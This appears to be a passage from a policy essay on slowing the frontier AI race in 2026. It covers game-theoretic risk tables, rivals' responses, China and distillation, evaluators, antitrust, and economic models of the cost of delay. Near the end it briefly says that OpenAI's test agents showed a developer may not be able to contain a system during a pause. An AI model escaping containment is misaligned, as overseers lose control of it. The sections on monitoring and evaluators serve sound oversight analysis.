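The risks of disaster below follow from their formulas, assuming a rival's success is worth half as much as one's own (e = 0.5). A team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in skill at µ = 1, but only a fifth of it at µ = 5.

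| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to an AI race usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If teams do know their own skill, sharing that information can be safer than keeping it private when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low.

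AI companies in 2026 are probably closest to the bottom row, since anyone can test a rival's public models. Inspectors make defection easier to detect, but if their reports also show the leading company how close its nearest rival is, it has more reason to hurry. An inspector could avoid this by reporting whether a company kept its promises without publishing how capable its unreleased models are.

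Armstrong and colleagues model AI development as a single race with one winner. Real companies release one AI system after another and can respond to what the others did last time, which gives them more chances to build trust than a single race would.

### How rivals responded to Anthropic

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it reserved for vetted defenders. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in two weeks, so it did not build the model in response to Anthropic's decision. It might have moved the release date forward to win customers, but there is no public evidence that it did.

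Anthropic also gave up less than the developer that paces alone in the game. It kept using Mythos internally while withholding it from the public, so it lost sales but not research time. This makes pacing deployment easier to do alone than pacing development.

Delaying training is closer to what the game describes. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published proposals for shared limits hours after Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, but reports no matching delay. OpenAI's September pause was a response to its own security failure, not to a rival's restraint. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it was too early to know whether anyone would use the extra weeks to catch up.

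In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier looked "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. That would be encouraging if the companies were copying each other's restraint, but releases could also have slowed because OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack or because the White House was planning to vet new models.

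It is also unclear how much a company loses by slowing down. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the training delay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the delay to be ruinous. A long slowdown would be harder to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August, and many of those commitments run for years.

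Amodei thinks competition can spread safety practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon committed OpenAI to the same step.

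OpenAI gave up far less by making that promise than it would have by delaying. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Anthropic runs two races at once, because it tries to build the most capable AI in order to set an example of safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He argues that the leader has the most influence over everyone else's practices, but adds that the strategy also works to some extent for a company that is behind. If so, Anthropic could accept a smaller lead and keep some of that influence.

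### Copying and the race with China

A slowdown agreed among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, whose open-weight models trailed the best closed models by roughly four to ten months in 2026. Part of their progress comes from distillation, or training on American models' answers. The news site Tokenfeed reported that in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

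If Chinese developers depend on American models, slowing the Americans also slows them. Suppose an American company leads by L months and then falls d months behind its own schedule. If a share k of that delay passes on to its follower, the remaining lead is

L − (1 − k) × d

If a leader with a six-month lead makes a six-month slowdown, a follower that works independently (k = 0) catches up completely. A follower that can only copy (k = 1) stays six months behind, and one in between (k = 0.5) ends up three months behind. The value of k is uncertain, and it probably falls as the gap closes, because a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. The argument therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a long one.

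In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to get ahead, because the leads don't last. The gap between American and Chinese systems on performance tests shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage. It is less convincing to people who believe a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI can build its own successors. A small gap also means a short delay could use up the whole lead.

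LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* identifies two main proposals, holding back Chinese AI development and making a deal. Amodei wants both. He would restrict chip exports, crack down on distillation and improve security at American companies. He would also seek an agreement with China that bans certain dangerous uses, requires testing before release and limits how fast AI can improve itself. The restrictions can undermine efforts to reach an agreement, because China may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. But they also give the United States something to offer, and LawAI recommends trading them for an agreement on pace.

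Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which is far longer than any American lead, so he considers a deal with China probably essential. He wants an immediate pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei believes that safety work during a much shorter slowdown could make the risk very small, so he needs a deal less. The two disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and someone who thinks it will take ten years can't rely on export controls to provide that much time.

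Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Data centres are large enough to find, as missile bases were, but an inspector who finds one still has to work out whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The two governments have started with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much simpler than inspections.

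### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,200 people eventually signed. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research, in case the world needed to slow it later, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

According to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, but hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI, an important competitor, seems to have signed.

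Signing a letter doesn't make racing less profitable, so it changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. It can help in the game of trust, where each company needs to know that the others are worried too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed was that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate.

The cautious wording made it easier to collect signatures, but it also hid disagreements. Someone who wanted a slowdown within months could sign the same letter as someone who hoped never to need one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the signatories were playing down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares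 much of his concern but thinks important supporters would not have signed a more strongly worded letter.

Companies were also supporting a policy that could make pacing harder. The AI Daily Brief reported that, days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. Open models have advantages for security and competition, but nobody can recall copies of them after release, and any agreement to slow AI would have to deal with that.

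### Evaluators with desks but no authority

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they could report incidents and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps can overlap, but a company can take only the first on its own, and Anthropic has begun doing so.

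In terms of the game, embedded evaluators raise q, the chance of detecting a broken promise, but they don't impose the fine. A company they catch might lose customers, employees or political support, and if those losses are smaller than the gain from racing, it will race anyway.

Karpf makes a similar criticism of Amodei's comparison with banking. Supervisors can work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy penalties. At Anthropic, someone has to pay the evaluators, and Karpf notes that the company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff they work beside may hope to be hired by Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money may come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

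Critics are right that outside evaluators lack authority, but they undervalue the evaluators' access. METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack, yet the public still learned a great deal from the investigation that OpenAI's customers could not have found out on their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that most outside evaluators can only ask, warn or publish. They add that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks, which legislators later made binding. By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would let the government block dangerous models. If Congress passed such a law, it would provide the missing penalty.

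### The White House accord and OpenAI's yardstick

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

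The accord brought in xAI, but it sets no limit on pace and creates no legal duties. A company could follow every provision and still release models as fast as before. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for AI safety. The accord gives no one a reason to stop racing, but it could support a later agreement on pace because auditors would already be in place.

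An agreement on pace also needs a definition of racing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' proposals. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have scored below 0.8. Companies would promise not to go below a chosen score until their monitoring and security reached agreed milestones. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar industry-wide limit that would rise as safety research improved.

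A numerical limit on perplexity is easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. But perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still race by using reinforcement learning afterwards to make a model much better at hacking or research. A workable rule would also need to test what models can do, and those tests would have to change as models learned to pass them.

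### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI business), alleging that the companies broke American antitrust law by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement. They say the agreement harms paying subscribers, who would get worse products for their money.

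The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked documents. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote that some safety discussions between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

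Anyone bringing an antitrust case over a slowdown has to prove that the companies agreed to it. Companies may respond to each other's public statements and make similar decisions separately, and working together on safety tests is different from agreeing to delay products. If companies did agree to slow down, good intentions might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

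The law therefore discourages the private agreement that would solve the prisoner's dilemma, while leaving companies free to slow down alone. A requirement from Congress would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace development. A commenter on its blog replied that no law allows this. The disputed use of export controls against Fable 5 suggests that officials can find powers to act quickly, but that courts may not uphold them.

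### Who benefits from a slower race?

Karpf mainly objects that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. The company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made them, and he wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather regulators enforced existing law aggressively and held companies liable for harm.

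Large companies can all benefit from rules that keep small ones out, so support from OpenAI and Google doesn't resolve this concern. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

A speed limit, by contrast, can help competitors catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind can keep going. A cap on capability would hold the leader back even more, since the leader would have to stop while everyone else caught up. Karpf's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive compliance rules than against limits on pace. A cap would still protect established companies from a newcomer able to overtake them.

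Sacks made a more specific version of the complaint in a post quoted by InfoQ. He says that model legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, whereas the true frontier is around 10^27, a hundred times higher. The count would include all earlier training, so a start-up that made small adjustments to a large open-weight model could face the same audits and reporting duties as the company that built it. Amodei says he supports rules that fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies.

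Legislators could fix this without giving up the rules. California and New York already set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Congress could set a higher one, raise it as frontier models use more compute, and count only the training that a company does itself. Such an amendment would keep everything Anthropic says it wants, so the company's response would be a fair test of its motives.

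## What waiting costs

Even if every company kept to a slowdown, so that none fell behind a rival, people would still miss out on whatever AI could have done for them in the meantime. Some of these losses are fairly easy to count, such as injuries that a safer machine would have prevented. Estimates of others depend on guesses about what medicine will look like in fifty years.

### How much safer a year has to make a system

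Suppose a system prevents 1,000 injuries a year and causes 200, and something better will replace it in ten years whatever happens. If its developer releases it now, it prevents a net 800 injuries a year, or 8,000 in total. After a year's delay it has only nine years left. If the developer uses that year to remove a share f of the injuries the system causes, the delay breaks even when

9 × (800 + 200f) = 8,000

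or f = 0.44. The year has to make the system 44 percent less harmful. For a system that prevents B injuries a year, causes H and has N years before its replacement, the required share is

f = (B − H) / (H × (N − 1))

| Injuries prevented and caused each year | Required cut in harm, five years of use | Required cut in harm, ten years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 900 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 and 200 | 100% | 44% |
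| 1,000 and 20 | Impossible | Impossible |

Delaying a system that is barely worth having does little harm, but the harm becomes very large when the system is already good. In the last row, even making the system perfectly safe couldn't offset the harm from a one-year delay. By Waymo's own comparison, its driverless cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have. A one-year delay to such cars would have to eliminate about half of their remaining crashes to avoid increasing the total over ten years.

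The formula is biased toward delay, because if a developer could make the improvements just as fast with the system in service, waiting would only lose the first year's 800.

H has to include disasters that probably won't happen. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that injures 10 million people adds 1,000 expected injuries a year. The system in the second row would then do more harm than good, and its developer shouldn't release it at all until that chance is much lower. Two people who agree about every injury on record can still disagree about the delay if only one of them accepts the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

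### Late treatments, output and protection

If chemists get a better AI model six months late, a new drug arrives at most six months late, and probably less if something else was holding up the project. Developing a cancer drug takes 6 to 12 years on average, and trials on patients take up much of that time.

Lost output is easier to estimate, at least for AI as people used it in 2026. A six-month freeze on new uses would keep generative AI out of about 0.8 percent of American working hours. Workers reported saving time equal to about a third of the hours they used it, so the freeze would forgo savings of roughly 0.3 percent of working time. American pay and benefits come to about $16 trillion a year, so the loss is about $45 billion, or around $130 per American, for each year that AI use stays six months behind.

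The loss would be far larger if AI were about to speed up the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) doubts this will happen soon, because production is a chain of tasks and the weakest links hold back the rest. For example, a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. Growth takes off only when machines can do nearly every task in the chain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the journal version of this argument.

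Jones points out that weak links may also bring the dangers forward, since breaking one link can stop the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software might help a criminal bring down the financial system, even though it can't double national income. If Jones is right, delaying the most dangerous abilities would reduce output relatively little in the near term.

Delay can also keep useful security tools from defenders. Anthropic's customers patched about 700 flaws a week with its security tool for businesses, so a nine-week delay to that tool would have left over 6,000 flaws open for longer. The harm depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found, and on whether the delay also kept the tool from attackers.

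### Drugs approved too early and too late

Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades, and researchers have measured both kinds of error, approving drugs too early and approving them too late. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug that shows promising early signs, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated how accelerated approval affected about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, who got cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020.

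Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, or five months each on average. But more than half of them took drugs for uses that did not lengthen survival, and 17 percent took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Three approvals, for one melanoma treatment and two lung cancer treatments, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures cover only survival and spending, not the side effects patients suffered from drugs that did not help them.

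*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates how many years of life are lost when cancer drugs are approved late. For each of 27 trials in which a drug lengthened survival, it multiplies the median gain by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. The median result is 79,920 life-years lost worldwide per drug for each year of delay, equivalent to about 240,000 people each losing four months. This is close to an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that every dying patient would get the drug and includes only drugs that worked.

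Drugs that turn out to be dangerous are less common than drugs that turn out to be useless. Of the 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

Speeding up only some reviews seems to help. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that drugs with priority review, a faster version of the normal process, were twice as likely to need label changes later. But their median benefit was equivalent to about 64 days of full health, compared with less than three days for other drugs. The FDA reserves priority review for drugs that look important, so the faster review didn't cause the difference in benefit. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for drug design quickly and take longer to review one that writes exploits.

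Some delays produce no new knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the FDA held its key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

The case for caution is in one respect stronger for AI than for drugs. A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug bears most of the risk and may have little to lose, whereas a hospital hacked with the help of AI never agreed to take the risk. Accelerated approval also works only if somebody does the follow-up studies. Naci and colleagues report that nearly half of the uses the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. An AI company that promises to study harms after release could also fail to finish the work.

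### When a delay stores up a bigger step

Holding back releases while development continues creates an overhang, a gap between the best model a company has and the best one it has released. Suppose a company's best model gains one level of ability each month, and the company normally releases each level as soon as it is ready. If it stops releasing for six months but keeps training, the gap grows to six levels.

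| How releases resume | Largest step for users | When users catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Six levels | Immediately |
| Two levels a month | Two levels | After six months |
| One level a month | One level | Never, they stay six months behind |

An overhang is mainly a problem when a company keeps developing models while holding back their release, then ends the restraint abruptly. After a six-month delay, users would meet six months of new abilities, and new ways for things to go wrong, without having practised on the models in between. The company can avoid this jump by releasing in steps, unless a rival publishes a similar model and makes the steps pointless.

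Pausing development as well as deployment keeps unreleased models from accumulating, but chips and methods may continue to improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both agree to pause. If the follower broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up. After 24 months of full compliance, much more computing power would be available for cheating, so the follower would need less than six months and inspectors would have less than half as long to notice.

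A laboratory can also use the extra computing power for safety. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original research schedule. It could spend the first months entirely on safety research, then follow the original schedule and use the spare compute for more safety work. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the version of this policy that keeps the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling with the least loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services. An overhang of chips is therefore dangerous mainly if the laboratory uses them to rush through the research it postponed.

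The releases of 2026 are weak evidence about overhang, because the delays were short and most ended gradually. In the nine weeks between Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, people could practise on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic later unblocked only some of Fable's hacking abilities. When Fable 5 came back after the government's order, it was the same model users had lost, so they faced no larger jump in capability.

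By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both reportedly had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so the conditions for a real overhang were in place. If either company releases its best model all at once, that will be a much better test than anything before it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

For the most advanced AI, the loss from waiting could be enormous, and so could the loss from not waiting. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models the choice with two numbers. Using AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, and each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

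v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since people's choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth some $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

With growth (g) of 10 percent and a yearly risk (δ) of 1 percent, people should use the AI until v(c) reaches g / δ, which is 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), where each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, it takes 40 years. In that time consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a 1 in 3 chance that everyone dies. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient γ of 2), people should stop after 4.5 years,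 when the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g / δ is 5. Because v(c) is already 6, they shouldn't start in either case.

In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
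| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because extra money adds very little to the well-being of someone who is already rich. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they are measured in the same units as the risk. Halving the death rate would make an extinction risk of more than 1 in 4 acceptable. The acceptable risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether advanced AI would extend lives, and by how much.

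Jones models the deployment of an AI that already exists, with society deciding whether to use it and for how long. The main objection is that the model has no option to wait and make the AI safer. Jones concedes that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* (2024) by adding economic growth from other sources and a pause in deployment for safety work, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

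*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 per person. By that standard, a six-month lag in workplace AI, which would cost $130 per American, is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 75,000. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, and a lag in office software might well not reduce the risk at all. The calculation also leaves out any deaths caused by delays in medical advances.

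### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Waiting may itself be risky if the world is already in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of extinction, even if each new technology makes the next few years more dangerous. Suppose the world has to pass through a technological stage with a 0.1 percent risk each year. The total risk is about 2 percent if that takes 20 years and about 1 percent if it takes 10. If the world never left that stage, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

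That holds when the danger comes from having a technology. It may not hold when the danger comes from introducing new ones. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, then doubling the speed halves the time but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. Total risk changes by a factor of

2^(ζ − 1)

At ζ = 0, going twice as fast halves the total risk. At ζ = 1, speed makes no difference. This is like drawing balls from an urn that contains a few deadly ones, where the risk depends only on the number of draws. At ζ = 2, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. For AI, ζ could easily be above 1 if researchers need the results of one experiment to make the next one safe.

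Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on people becoming more careful as they get richer. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, and the sacrifice hurts less when everyone is well off. Risk then rises at first and later falls, so faster growth brings the safe period closer. Governments may not behave like this planner, particularly if they are racing each other, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn the result.

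The paper also covers only the case where all technology speeds up at once. Speeding up AI while vaccines and computer security progress at their usual pace could raise the risk. A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), finds that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is an argument against general stagnation, but it has little bearing on how fast any one technology should advance.

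Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model treats development and deployment differently. Development raises what society could consume, while the planner can give up some of that consumption by banning the use of risky technologies. They stress that they are not arguing against regulating use, and faster growth helps in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. So someone could accept the whole argument and still favour slow deployment of dangerous AI.

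### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts them as a cost of delay, on the assumption that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure ageing. If people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

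(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This compares launching now with never launching, and Bostrom's later models allow waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The basic trade-off fits in one line. If a share m of people die each year and safety work removes a share s of the remaining risk, then another year of waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about

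m / (m + s)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (s) and 2.5 percent of people die each year (m), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20 percent. Waiting another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, but the same share of people would die before the launch.

| Who or what is lost by waiting | Yearly loss, m | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50 percent |
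|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at Bostrom's constant death rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Existing people, at today's actual death rate | 0.76% | 7% | 19 years |
| All future generations, if other dangers could end humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 37 years |

Bostrom's 2.5 percent gives the right average life expectancy but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. The actual rate is less than a third of that, though it would rise as today's population aged, which would shorten the wait in the second row. The third row, which uses an invented figure for other dangers, shows how much the answer depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today, and on that view extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people. For someone who also cares about everyone who might live later, extinction is far worse than delay, so they should wait much longer.

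Critics have mostly attacked this assumption and how readers might use it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum version of the paper, expected people to quote it in support of moving fast, even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that a view can be worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics, even if it should be rejected overall.

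Bostrom finds that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This is because safety researchers probably learn fastest in the first weeks and months after they have the finished system to study, and more slowly after a year or so. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best length of the pause depends on the results, so a system that keeps failing is deployed later. The plan assumes that the developer can contain the system during the pause, but OpenAI's test agents showed in July 2026 that this is far from certain.

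Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong in practice. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where fewer outsiders would see it. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and then the people waiting for AI's benefits would never get them.
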